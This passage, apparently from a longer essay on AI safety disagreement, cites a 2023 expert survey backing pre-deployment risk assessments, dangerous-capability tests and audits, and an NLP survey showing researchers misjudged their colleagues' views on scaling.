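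*Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) offers some evidence of common ground on particular measures. It reports a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. On average they agreed with all 50 statements about what AGI developers should do, and 98% supported risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models. Agreeing with a statement is easy, though, and a skeptic might support a test but object to delaying a release for it. Vera and Otto should ask each other which drawbacks they would accept for a measure, as well as whether they support it.

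They should also ask what others believe rather than guess. The NLP researchers expected 47% of their colleagues to believe that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did.
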